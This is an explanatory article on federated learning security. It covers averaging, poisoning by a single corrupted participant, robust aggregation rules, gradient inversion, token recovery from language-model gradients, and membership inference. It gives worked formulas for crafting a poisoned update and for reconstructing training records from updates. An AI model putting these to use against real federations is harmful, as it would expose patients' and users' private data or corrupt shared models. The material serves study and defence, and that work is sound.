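# Weakest-link security in federated learning: devices, channels and leakage from small local datasets

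## How federated learning works and what can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without first gathering the data in one place. Each party (a participant, or in most papers a "client") trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with phones in mind. The text people type on their phones is excellent for training a keyboard to predict the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, list newer uses, such as Apple's speech recognition for Siri, hospitals that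 train on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors.

Federated learning leaves the records with the participants, which McMahan and colleagues presented partly as a security measure. They argued that an attacker could target only the device, instead of the device and the cloud, although participants would still have to place some trust in the server. In June 2025, two European data protection authorities concluded that the same design leaves more to defend, because more devices mean more models and more transfers. Which view is closer to the truth depends on what travels between the participants and the server, and on who can access it along the way.

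### Weights, gradients and updates

A neural network is in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues tested, a small one for reading handwritten digits, has 199,210 of them. To train it, a program runs the network on some records and measures the error with a single number, the loss. It then works out the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Finally it moves every weight a small step the other way, and starts again. In symbols:

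w ← w − η ∇F(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, F for the average loss on the records, ∇F for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

An update is what a participant sends after training on its local data. It may be a single gradient or, after many steps, the change in the weights. Some systems send the new weights instead, which is equivalent because the server knows the old ones. An update doesn't contain the records themselves, but it depends on them and sometimes reveals their contents clearly. McMahan and colleagues gave an example in a footnote. In a simple text model with one input for each dictionary word, the gradient entry is zero for any word the user never typed, so the non-zero entries reveal the user's vocabulary. They expected the summed gradients of a large, dense network to be harder to attack, without ruling out attacks. They also pointed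 out that an update can never hold more information than the records behind it and generally holds much less, but how much less is hard to determine.

### One round of training

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, describe a typical training process as a loop of five steps:

1. The server picks participants from those available. A phone usually has to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
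2. The chosen participants download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each participant runs the program on its own records and arrives at an update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them. It may stop waiting for slow participants once enough have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2016 and which most companies' platforms still use, according to *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026). The server takes an average of the participants' weights, in which each participant counts in proportion to its number of records:

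w(new) = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n_K/n) · w_K

In this formula, w_k is participant k's weights after local training, n_k is the number of records it trained on, and n is the total number of records across all K participants in the round. If every participant takes one gradient step on all its data, the result is the same as one step of ordinary training on the pooled records. FedAvg lets participants take many steps before they report, because on phones communication limits training far more than computation does. In the original experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

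Suppose that a clinic with 20 patient records, a town hospital with 200 and a university hospital with 2,000 train a model together, using 2,220 records in total. Each makes five passes over its records in batches of ten, so the clinic takes 10 steps, the town hospital 100 and the university hospital 1,000. The example tracks one weight, which starts the round at 0.50. The local changes below are invented to show the arithmetic.

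| Participant | Records | Share of the average | Local change in the weight | Contribution to the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 20 | 0.9% | +0.40 | +0.0036 |
| Town hospital | 200 | 9.0% | +0.10 | +0.0090 |
| University hospital | 2,000 | 90.1% | +0.02 | +0.0180 |
| Together | 2,220 | 100% | | +0.0306 |

The shared weight moves from 0.50 to about 0.531. An unweighted average would have moved it to 0.673, mostly because of 20 patients' records. The clinic therefore has very little influence on the shared model, as long as it reports honestly (the formula checks neither its weights nor its record count). But averaging does not protect the clinic's privacy from the server, which in the basic protocol receives the clinic's full update before diluting it. That update contains a change of +0.40 for this weight and a corresponding change for every other weight in the network, all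 computed from 20 people's records.

Averaging two good networks can produce a useless one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images each. The averaged network was bad when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a significantly lower loss on the full training set than either original network. This is why all participants begin a round from the same model. It also creates a security problem, because the server must send the current model to every participant it selects, including any dishonest ones.

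### Phones and hospitals

There are two kinds of federation, and their usual names come from Avent and colleagues. A cross-device federation consists of phones or other consumer devices, typically between a million and ten billion of them. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the selected devices are expected to drop out before finishing. Most devices take part in a given training task only once, and the server has no identifiers it can use to address them.

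A cross-silo federation consists of organisations, typically between 2 and 100, which are nearly always online and may join every round. The server can identify each one, so if a hospital repeatedly sends strange updates, its partners can examine its history. A phone that sends a strange update, by contrast, is gone by the next round. But a dishonest hospital receives every version of the shared model, whereas a phone may receive only one.

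Small local datasets occur in both phone and hospital federations. McMahan and colleagues expected a phone federation to have many more participants than records per participant on average. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains that the total number of patients in medicine may be large, but their records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them. This scattering is a large part of why hospitals federate.

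### Where someone can read or alter an update

Security specialists usually try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can learn it, integrity means that nobody can change data or a model without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, translates these into the goals of attackers in machine learning: learning about the training data, making the model give incorrect output, and disrupting access to the model.

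Attackers also differ in how far they will go. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. A malicious party will also break the protocol, for example by sending false updates. A server or phone that is harmless when honest-but-curious can be dangerous when malicious, so a security claim means little unless it is clear which kind of attacker it covers.

Each participant's device computes an update from local records. An attacker who controls the device can copy those records directly instead of inferring them from the update. The attacker can also falsify the records before training or falsify the update itself, both of which are forms of poisoning.

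Each participant then uploads its update to the server. If the connection is not encrypted, an eavesdropper can read the update, and if nothing verifies the update's origin and content, an attacker can replace it. An attack here affects one participant's traffic at a time, unless the attacker is close enough to the server to intercept everyone's.

The server is a much better position for an attacker. An honest-but-curious server can inspect every update from every round, unless the participants use a protocol such as secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates. A malicious server can also actively interfere with training. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) covers one such attack, in which the server sends different versions of the model to different participants and learns about their data from how their updates differ.

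An eavesdropper on the download obtains the shared model, which every selected participant receives anyway. An attacker who can alter the download gains more, because the participant will train on whatever model the attacker supplies and send back the result.

Finally, the other participants never see one another's updates directly, but they do see the combined model. If the university hospital in the example knows the total number of records, it can subtract its own contribution of +0.0180 from the overall change of +0.0306, which leaves +0.0126, the joint contribution of the clinic and the town hospital. In a federation of two, the same subtraction gives the other party's update exactly. With thousands of phones, it gives the combined contribution of all the others, which is far less informative. More people can gain access to the model once training ends. Avent and colleagues note that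 a company may install the final model on hundreds of millions of devices, and that anyone who fully controls one of those devices can examine the model's weights.

In the newest version of Google's system, described by Daly and colleagues, phones encrypt the training data and upload it, instead of a model update, to trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a server's processor that can prove which program they run. Google now trains models for its Gboard keyboard this way. In 2019, Avent and colleagues, many of them at Google, had strongly preferred sending gradients to such an environment over sending raw examples, because less would leak if the hardware protection failed. Google's definition of federated learning used to require that raw data stay with the participant, but now requires that the participant keep control over what others may do with it.

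### The weakest-link claim

The June 2025 warning came from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, and the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD). Their joint report appeared on 10 June in the EDPS's *TechDispatch* series, which explains new technologies and gives a preliminary view of their effects on privacy. EDPS and AEPD (2025) write that unless security covers the whole ecosystem, attackers could "attack the weakest link and then compromise the whole system".

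They give several reasons. Local models sit on participants' devices and then travel to the server, so an attacker can target them on the device, in transit or on the server. Local models early in training also reveal more than the combined one, because each has just learned from one participant's data and may preserve traces of particular records. An attacker could use those traces to reconstruct records (gradient inversion, when they start from an update) or to find out whether a given person's record was in the training set (membership inference). Poisoned data on any one device may bias the shared model. Phones are also hard to defend, since most owners lack the expertise and resources of an organisation. The last two points build on an earlier observation by EDPS (2022) that the distributed design makes some attacks easier, including model poisoning, and that classic defences did not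 protect well enough against them.

Anyone who repeats the weakest-link slogan should also mention the substantial caveats in the 2025 report. EDPS and AEPD consider it complicated to reconstruct training data from exchanged updates. They expect reconstruction to work for only a fraction of the data, and in most cases perhaps not at all, depending on the set-up. They also think a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the personal data used in training, because the data is not stored centrally. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that one weak link can compromise the whole system, at least if "compromise" means exposing everyone's records. The report is an overview that draws on published research and contains no experiments of its own, and the EDPS states that the report's contents do not represent an EDPS policy position.

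Much of the difficulty comes from the word "compromise", which covers several kinds of harm. Suppose a thief steals the computer on which the clinic trains its model, along with whatever credentials it needs to join the federation. Three questions then arise, and they need separate answers:

- Can the thief corrupt the shared model, and so harm the patients of all three institutions, by sending false updates in the clinic's name?
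- Can the thief learn about patients at the other two, using the models that the server keeps sending to the clinic?
- Or does the theft expose only the clinic's own 20 records?

A yes to either of the first two questions would support the weakest-link claim, though for different reasons and with different remedies. If the theft only exposes the clinic's records, the claim fails in this case, because the clinic's carelessness doesn't harm the university hospital's patients. A break-in at the server is a different case, because all participants depend on the server, no matter how well they protect their own machines.

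The reasons that EDPS and AEPD give address some of these questions more than others. Their argument about poisoning concerns the first question. For the second, they give only a general warning that attackers can sometimes extract personal data from a finished model, which every participant receives. Most of their discussion of confidentiality is about revealing local models. This concerns the third question, because a local model mainly reveals the data of the participant that trained it.

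## What theory says about one corrupted participant

A larger federation gives an attacker more ways in. Suppose that each of n participants has a probability p of falling under an attacker's control, independently of the others. All of them stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the attacker controls at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of twenty hospitals has an independent 2% chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least one is corrupted is 33%. For 100,000 phones at 0.01% each, it is 99.995%, and the attacker controls ten phones on average. These probabilities are illustrative, but *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) also treats 0.01% as a practical share of participants for an attacker who alters updates to control. The researchers object that published attacks assume shares of up to 25%, which for Google's Gboard keyboard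 would mean 250 million phones.

Even if the federation almost certainly contains an attacker, some rounds may not include one. If the server picks 1,000 of the 100,000 phones at a time, each round has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten attackers.

Participants' risks are not fully independent, because they run the same training program and one flaw in it exposes all of them at once. Suppose that the hospitals' entire 2% risk comes from such a flaw. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one hospital falls from 33% to 2%, but a successful attacker then controls all twenty. The chance of losing ten or more is also 2%, whereas with independent risks it would be below two in a trillion. So for a given p, assuming independence can overstate the risk of losing at least one participant while greatly understating the risk of losing a majority, and most of the defences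 below fail against a majority.

### One participant can dictate an average

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether through malice or malfunction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single one is enough to control any rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights. Let the server compute

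F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where V₁ to Vₙ are the updates and none of the weights λ is zero. FedAvg is a rule of this kind. The lemma states that participant n can make F equal any target U. To prove it, write S for the weighted sum of everyone else's updates, and let participant n send

Vₙ = (U − S) / λₙ

The server then computes F = S + λₙ(U − S)/λₙ = U, as the attacker wanted.

Ten participants with equal weights are training a model with one parameter. Nine send an update of +1. The tenth wants the average to be −1, so it sends −19, which gives (9 − 19)/10 = −1.

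An attacker can make up for a participant's small share of the data by dividing the contribution they need by that share. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the clinic holds 0.9% of the records and the other two contribute +0.0270 to the shared weight. A thief who wants that weight to move by −0.40 needs the clinic to contribute −0.4270, so they send −0.4270 / 0.009 ≈ −47.4 in the clinic's name.

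The attacker has to know S. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. In *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) consider this unrealistic in a typical federation, but add that the attacker can often estimate S well enough. Once a model is close to its final state, updates barely change from round to round, so an attacker can take the last change in the shared model and subtract its own contribution. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the tenth participant believes that the others' values sum to 8.5 instead of 9, it sends −18.5 and gets an average of −0.95. However, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expect the damage to last only a few rounds, possibly just one.

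Blanchard and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that one corrupted participant can prevent training from ever converging. Their model assumes the attacker takes part in every round, as a dishonest hospital might, but a phone usually takes part only once. Shejwalkar and colleagues reject the claim for large phone federations because, in their simulations, plain averaging still converged at realistic shares of corrupted phones, with some loss of accuracy. These simulations don't contradict the lemma, which concerns what one update can do to one round.

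The result is also limited to corruption. It does not give the thief a way to read the other hospitals' records, and it assumes that the server is honest.

### Limiting the size of an update

The attack above needs a very large update, so an obvious defence is to limit size. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norm clipping sets a threshold τ and shortens anything longer:

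update ← update × min(1, τ / ‖update‖)

Clipping scales the whole update by one factor, so its direction doesn't change. With τ = 1 in the example of ten participants, the server cuts −19 to −1 and the average becomes (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, the lowest value the corrupted participant could have caused. In general, one corrupted participant can shift an equally weighted average by at most 2τ/n from its value with an honest update, and f of them can shift it by at most 2fτ/n.

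The server still has to choose τ. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) proposes setting it to the median norm of the updates received that round, because a corrupted minority cannot control a median.

Clipping also shortens honest updates. If nine honest participants send +1 and a tenth, also honest, sends +3, the true average is 1.2, but clipping at 1 reduces it to 1.0. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) derives a general upper limit on this error from the number of clipped updates and how far each exceeds the threshold. The error in this example, 0.2, equals that limit.

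An attacker can stay within the threshold by adding a small bias in the same direction every round. The bias is hard to detect in any one round, but it accumulates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes such attacks, which defeated most earlier robust methods.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Other rules ignore extreme updates instead of shortening them. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines one such rule, the coordinate-wise median. For each weight of the network separately, the server sorts the participants' values and takes the middle one. If nine participants send +1 and one sends −19, the median is +1. As long as fewer than half of the participants are corrupted, the median stays within the range of the honest values. Among the three hospitals, the thief at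 the clinic can send any number and the median will still lie between +0.02 and +0.10, the values from the other two.

The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. It discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, so someone has to choose f in advance. With f = 1, the example again gives +1. But if two of the ten participants send −19, one of those values remains after trimming and the result is (7 − 19)/8 = −1.5. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that underestimating the number of corrupted participants can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

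Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed alongside their lemma, selects one participant's entire update. It scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. Krum leaves out distant updates because two colluding participants can manipulate a score that includes distances to all the others. Suppose eight honest participants send +1 and two attackers send −17 and −1. The −17 pulls the average of all ten to −1, which matches the second attacker's update. That update's sum of squared distances to all the others is 288, against 328 for each honest update, so it would be selected. Under Krum with f = 2, each honest update scores 0 and the attacker's update at −1 scores 24. Krum's guarantee requires that 2f + 2 < n and that honest updates do not vary too much.

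| Rule | Nine send +1, one sends −19 | Corrupted participants tolerated | Out of 10 | Out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Average clipped at 1 | +0.8 | No fixed number; each shifts the result by at most 2/n | – | – |
| Median | +1 | Fewer than half | 4 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | +1 | As many as it trims at each end, and fewer than half | 4 | 1 |
| Krum | +1 | f, if 2f + 2 < n | 3 | 0 |

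The last column matters for hospitals. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that the seven medical federations in FLamby, a standard set of test data split by real institution, have two to six members. With four hospitals, Krum is unusable and the trimmed mean equals the median, and no rule works if two of the four are corrupted.

The number of corrupted participants can also be misleading, because federations often weight participants by their number of records. A weighted median then depends on who holds the data. In one of Malkani's federations, for classifying skin images, one of the six centres holds 53.4% of the training data, so the weighted median copies that centre's update even when everyone is honest. An attacker who takes over that centre fully controls the shared model, whereas corrupting all five of the others would have no effect on the result.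 Malkani therefore advises filtering updates with every centre counted equally, then applying the weights. He assumes that hospitals report their record counts truthfully, which an attacker has no reason to do.

Random selection can also give corrupted participants a majority in some rounds. If 5 of 20 participants are corrupted and the server picks four per round, this happens in about 3% of rounds, and the chance of it happening at least once in a hundred rounds is 96%. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) notes that no method can withstand a corrupted majority. It reports that when such rounds occurred, training failed to converge without clipping but succeeded with it, because clipping limited the damage from those rounds. A more practical obstacle is that the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare individual updates, which secure aggregation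 hides from the server.

### Why differences between honest participants limit every rule

The median did so well in the example because the nine honest participants agreed exactly. Real participants have different patients or users, so their values usually differ. Suppose nine participants send +1 and the tenth sends −8. If the tenth is corrupted, the right answer is the honest average, +1. If the tenth is instead an honest hospital with unusual patients, and one of the other nine is corrupted, the honest average is (8 − 8)/9 = 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

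*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's robustness coefficient as the largest possible ratio of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average to the variance of the honest updates. In the same example, if the tenth participant is the corrupted one, the honest variance is zero and any error would make the ratio infinite, so a robust rule must answer +1. In the other case, that answer is off by 1 and the honest variance is 8, which gives a ratio of 1/8. No robust rule can therefore have a coefficient below 1/8 with one corrupted participant in ten. For f corrupted participants out of n, the lower bound is f/(n − 2f), which is 1/2 for one corrupted hospital in four.

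Krum does worse than the floor. Its coefficient is between 0.8 and 6.6 when one participant in ten is corrupted, according to the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues. The coefficient of Multi-Krum, a variant that averages the n − f best-scoring updates, is between 0.5 and 2.6. Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum, but nobody had proved it robust before Bareilles and colleagues did.

Overestimating the number of corrupted participants also raises the floor. Chen and colleagues show that if a rule is built to withstand g corrupted participants and only f are present, the floor becomes g/(n − f − g). In a federation of ten honest participants, preparing for four attackers instead of one raises it from 1/9 to 2/3.

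These errors carry over to the trained model. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training method there are cases in which the final loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at least an amount proportional to

δζ² / μ

Here δ is the share of corrupted participants, ζ² is an upper bound on the variance of the honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. More computation or more rounds cannot remove this error. If the honest participants' gradients differ twice as much, the minimum error is four times as high.

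Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found this description of the differences too restrictive, since even simple least-squares regression can violate any fixed limit on them. They let the variance of honest gradients reach G² + B²‖∇F‖², so that it can grow with the overall gradient ∇F. Under this assumption, training can withstand a corrupted share of less than

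1 / (2 + B²)

The limit on the corrupted share of participants is the familiar one half when B is zero, a third when B² is 1, and a fifth when B² is 3. Below the limit, the smallest guaranteed error is proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With ten participants and B² = 1, going from one corrupted participant to three multiplies this error by 21.

Participants' gradients also differ by chance, because each participant computes its gradient on a random batch of records. This noise creates its own error floor. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that participants can remove this floor by sending a running average of their recent gradients, a technique called momentum. Momentum doesn't lower the floor caused by differences in participants' data.

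Small datasets increase the damage from corruption, even if all participants draw their records from the same population. For n participants with k records each and a corrupted share α, Yin and colleagues show that the error in the learned weights cannot generally fall below the order of α/√k + 1/√(kn). The first term is the error due to corruption. It is ten times larger when participants hold 20 records each than when they hold 2,000, because honest updates from small datasets vary more, which makes corrupted updates harder to detect. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) adds a further error term for the noise that masks each participant's contribution. That term grows with the number of weights in the model, and the lower bound does not improve when participants have more records.

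Karimireddy and colleagues point out an important exception, which is that a sufficiently large model may fit every honest participant's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero, so an attacker who keeps sending large ones stands out, and training can reach the true optimum if the corrupted share is small enough. They think such a fit is possible in most realistic settings. It is much less plausible for a small model, or for hospitals whose records contradict one another because they diagnose or label cases differently.

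The server cannot be sure whether an unusual update is malicious, so defending against attackers can harm honest participants. Suppose that five honest participants send +1 and five send −1. Their average is 0. If an eleventh participant copies one of those sending +1, the median becomes +1, while the average rises only to 0.09. The server cannot filter out the copy because it is identical to an honest update. Karimireddy and colleagues call this the mimic attack. They also found that, even without an attacker, the median reached 80% accuracy on unevenly distributed images of handwritten digits, against 99% for plain averaging, because it ignored the rarer digits.

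Both small and large participants can lose influence. In Malkani's tests on heart disease data, the median gave the smallest of four hospitals, in Switzerland with 30 training patients, about half of an equal share of influence. On the skin images, the largest centre lost half its influence. In both cases, the affected participant's updates lay furthest from the rest. *FUSE* (2026) reports that a filter based on update size rejected 22 to 36% of the honest submissions with the highest loss, and 92% under the worst attack. These submissions come from the participants that the current model serves worst, who presumably have the most to gain from taking part. FUSE's own filter, which also considers the participants' losses, rejected at most 10% of these submissions.

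Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging participants' updates in random groups before applying a robust rule. Groups of two halve the variance between the rule's inputs, but they can double the corrupted share, since one corrupted member corrupts its group's average. With four hospitals, one of them corrupted, the rule would receive one honest average and one corrupted average, so it would have no honest majority to rely on.

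### Who has a reason to invest in security

The choice of aggregation rule also affects how much participants will spend on protecting themselves. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models a system that several parties protect together. Each party chooses how much effort to make, pays for it, and benefits if the system works. Varian compares three ways in which reliability can depend on their efforts, using the example of a walled city:

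- Weakest link: only the smallest effort counts, as when attackers come over the lowest point of the wall.
- Total effort: the efforts add up, as when the strength of one wall depends on the work of all its builders.
- Best shot: only the largest effort counts, as when there are several walls and just the highest one matters.

In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by making more effort than the least careful party, so everyone matches the effort chosen by the party with the lowest benefit relative to its costs. In the other two cases, the party with the highest benefit relative to its costs does all the work, and everyone else free-rides. When costs differ, Varian finds that adding parties tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable and a total-effort system more reliable.

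Plain averaging is a weakest-link system because one corrupted participant is enough to corrupt the model. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and their risks of being corrupted are independent. One hospital's security determines whether the model is safe only if the other nine are all uncorrupted. The probability of that is 83% if each of the nine has a 2% risk, but only 4% if each has a 30% risk. One hospital's carelessness therefore gives the others less reason to be careful.

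Clipped averaging is closer to total effort. With a threshold of 1, securing one more of the ten hospitals prevents a shift of up to 0.2, whatever the others do. Among 100,000 phones the figure is 0.00002, so no phone owner has a reason to spend anything on security for the model's sake. In Varian's model, the party with the most at stake does the security work, and here that is probably the company that runs the server.

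The median fits none of the three cases exactly, because the outcome depends on whether the attacker gains a majority. One hospital's security is decisive only if exactly four of the other nine are compromised. At a 2% risk each, the chance of that is about 1 in 55,000, so a hospital can neglect its defences with almost no effect on the model. If they all do so and the risk rises to 30%, the chance becomes 17%, and investing in security is worthwhile again. A flaw in the shared software would compromise them all, whatever each had decided about its own defences. Best shot would describe a federation in which any one hospital that noticed a damaged model could halt training for everyone.

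The remedies differ too. In a total-effort system, Varian recommends fining the party that could have prevented the failure most cheaply. In a weakest-link system, he recommends holding parties liable only if they fall short of a standard of due care, because making them liable for every failure does not generally produce the right level of effort. For hospitals that use plain averaging, the contract would set this standard as a minimum level of security, and a large hospital might do better to pay for the clinic's security than to add to its own.

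Hospitals also have a reason to invest under any rule, because they have their own patients' records to protect. But this reason is probably weakest for the clinic with 20 records, which under plain averaging is as useful to an attacker as the university hospital.

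## Why a model trained on few records reveals them

Even an honest participant can give an attacker useful information. When its update comes from only 20 records, each record has a large effect on the update.

### Recovering a record by division

In the simplest case, gradient inversion (reconstructing training records from an update) takes one division. A neuron in a linear layer (or "fully connected" layer) multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more adjustable number, the bias:

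z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let e, the error signal, be the rate at which the loss L changes as z changes. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂w₁ = e·x₁  ∂L/∂w₂ = e·x₂  ∂L/∂b = e

Each weight's gradient is an input times e, and the bias's gradient is e itself, so dividing the first by the second gives the input. Suppose a patient's record is (2, 5) and the error signal e is 0.3. The participant sends weight gradients of 0.6 and 1.5 and a bias gradient of 0.3, and the server computes (0.6/0.3, 1.5/0.3) = (2, 5). The server can do this without the weights or the patient's diagnosis, as long as e is not zero.

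*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that an attacker can recover the input of a linear layer anywhere in a network, whatever the other layers do. If the network has only linear layers with activation functions between them, the attacker can work backwards to the record itself. *Fidel* (2021) applies the same division to weight updates, which works after one training step because the learning rate cancels.

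Image-recognition networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across different parts of the image. In these networks, the division returns only the processed version of the image that reaches the first linear layer. To recover the image itself, an attacker can start with a random image, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the image until its gradient matches the real one. Geiping and colleagues match only the gradient's direction, because its length mainly reflects how far training has progressed.

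### Why batch size matters

Now add a second patient with record (4, 1) and error signal 0.1. The participant adds the two patients' gradients together before sending them.

| | Gradient of w₁ | Gradient of w₂ | Gradient of b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | (2, 5) |
| Second patient | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (4, 1) |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | (2.5, 4) |

The server obtains (2.5, 4), an average of the two patients' records in which the first counts three times as much because its error signal is three times as large. Infinitely many other pairs of records would give the same result.

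A real layer has many neurons, and each mixes the records in different proportions. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its z is negative, and a record that causes this adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. If another neuron responds only to the second patient, its ratio is exactly (4, 1). Neurons that respond to a single record are likely to be common in a batch of two, but much rarer in a batch of hundreds.

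Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARES* that larger batches also make the search for matching images less accurate, because the records' contributions get mixed together. But a malicious server can choose the neurons' biases so that different records activate different neurons. A large batch therefore protects much better against an honest-but-curious server than against a malicious one.

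Each weight in a gradient gives an attacker one equation, and each pixel is one unknown, so comparing the two counts gives a rough idea of what the attacker could recover. The digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues tested has 199,210 weights, and each of its images has 784 pixels, so one gradient contains as many numbers as 254 images, far more than twenty records contain. Even with enough equations, an attacker may not be able to solve them. Geiping and colleagues describe a case in which a network already fits several records perfectly, so the gradient is zero for all of them and the attacker can't use it to tell them apart.

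### Words and the hidden dimension

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in an embedding table with one row of numbers per token. As in the simple text model that McMahan and colleagues described, the rows that change reveal which words the participant used. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a participant trained on a particular text by checking whether the rows for all its words changed. The test never misses a text that was in the data, but it gives more false alarms as batches grow, because a large batch contains all the words of many texts that are not in it.

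The list of words is exact only in some models. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same table to read tokens and to predict the next one, and prediction changes nearly every row (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026, *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*). Pythia, a family of research models, uses separate tables, so the changed rows in its input table match the participant's words.

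*DAGER* (2024) describes a test that doesn't use the embedding table's gradient at all. It relies on attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The model represents each token by a vector of d numbers, where d is called the hidden dimension. The gradient of an attention layer's weight matrix has the form

G = Zᵀ E

where Z has one row for each token's vector and E has one row for each token's error signals. Every column of G is therefore a weighted sum of the token vectors. With b tokens, these columns span at most b dimensions, which is what mathematicians mean by saying that G has rank at most b. If b is less than d, the vectors of the tokens in the batch normally lie within that span, while any other token's vector almost certainly lies outside it. The server can test every token in the vocabulary this way. It then assembles sentences by checking which continuations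 also pass the test in the next layer.

If d were 3, two tokens would span a plane, and a third token's vector would be unlikely to lie exactly on it. Three tokens would normally span the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary would pass. This is why the method stops working once the number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension. With messages of 32 tokens each, that happens at 24 messages for Pythia-160M, where d is 768, and at 128 messages for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and a d of 4,096. A larger model therefore exposes more text to this attack.

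The limit applies to the test, but not necessarily to other attacks. Shrikanth and colleagues avoid it by subtracting the gradient of each sentence they recover, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. Noise makes an exact test unreliable because it spreads the gradient over all d dimensions. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead search for vectors as close as possible to the span, a method that tolerates some noise.

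### Overfitting and membership inference

An attacker needs only the finished model for membership inference, which means trying to determine whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained that model only on patients with a certain disease, membership also reveals the patient's diagnosis.

Attackers usually exploit overfitting, where a model does much better on its training records than on new ones. A large network can fit the records of 20 patients by memorising their peculiarities instead of learning a general pattern. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) notes in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that a very large model trained on a small dataset may overfit early in training, so stopping sooner doesn't necessarily prevent it.

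Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved how overfitting helps an attacker. In their set-up, a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is the share of training records correctly called members minus the share of fresh records wrongly called members. It is 0 for pure guessing and close to 1 for a nearly perfect attack. If the loss is never negative and never exceeds B, an attacker who answers "not a member" with probability loss/B has an advantage of exactly

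(average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The attacker then calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. If the clinic's local model is right about all 20 of its training patients but only 75% of new patients, the attacker's advantage is 0.25. If the university hospital's model is right about 92% of its training patients and 90% of new patients, the advantage is 0.02.

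This attack's advantage of 0.25 is a modest threat, because the attacker also labels 75% of the new patients as members. If a patient is equally likely to be a member or new, a "member" label is right only 57% of the time. But the attack is very crude, and the theorem doesn't rule out a better one that does much more damage.

A model that generalises well can still reveal its training records. Yeom and colleagues construct a training program that secretly marks the training records so that an accomplice can recognise them, yet barely reduces the model's performance on new records. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) reports finding vulnerable records, including those of cancer patients, in models that generalised well, and concludes that overfitting contributes to the leak but is not its fundamental cause.

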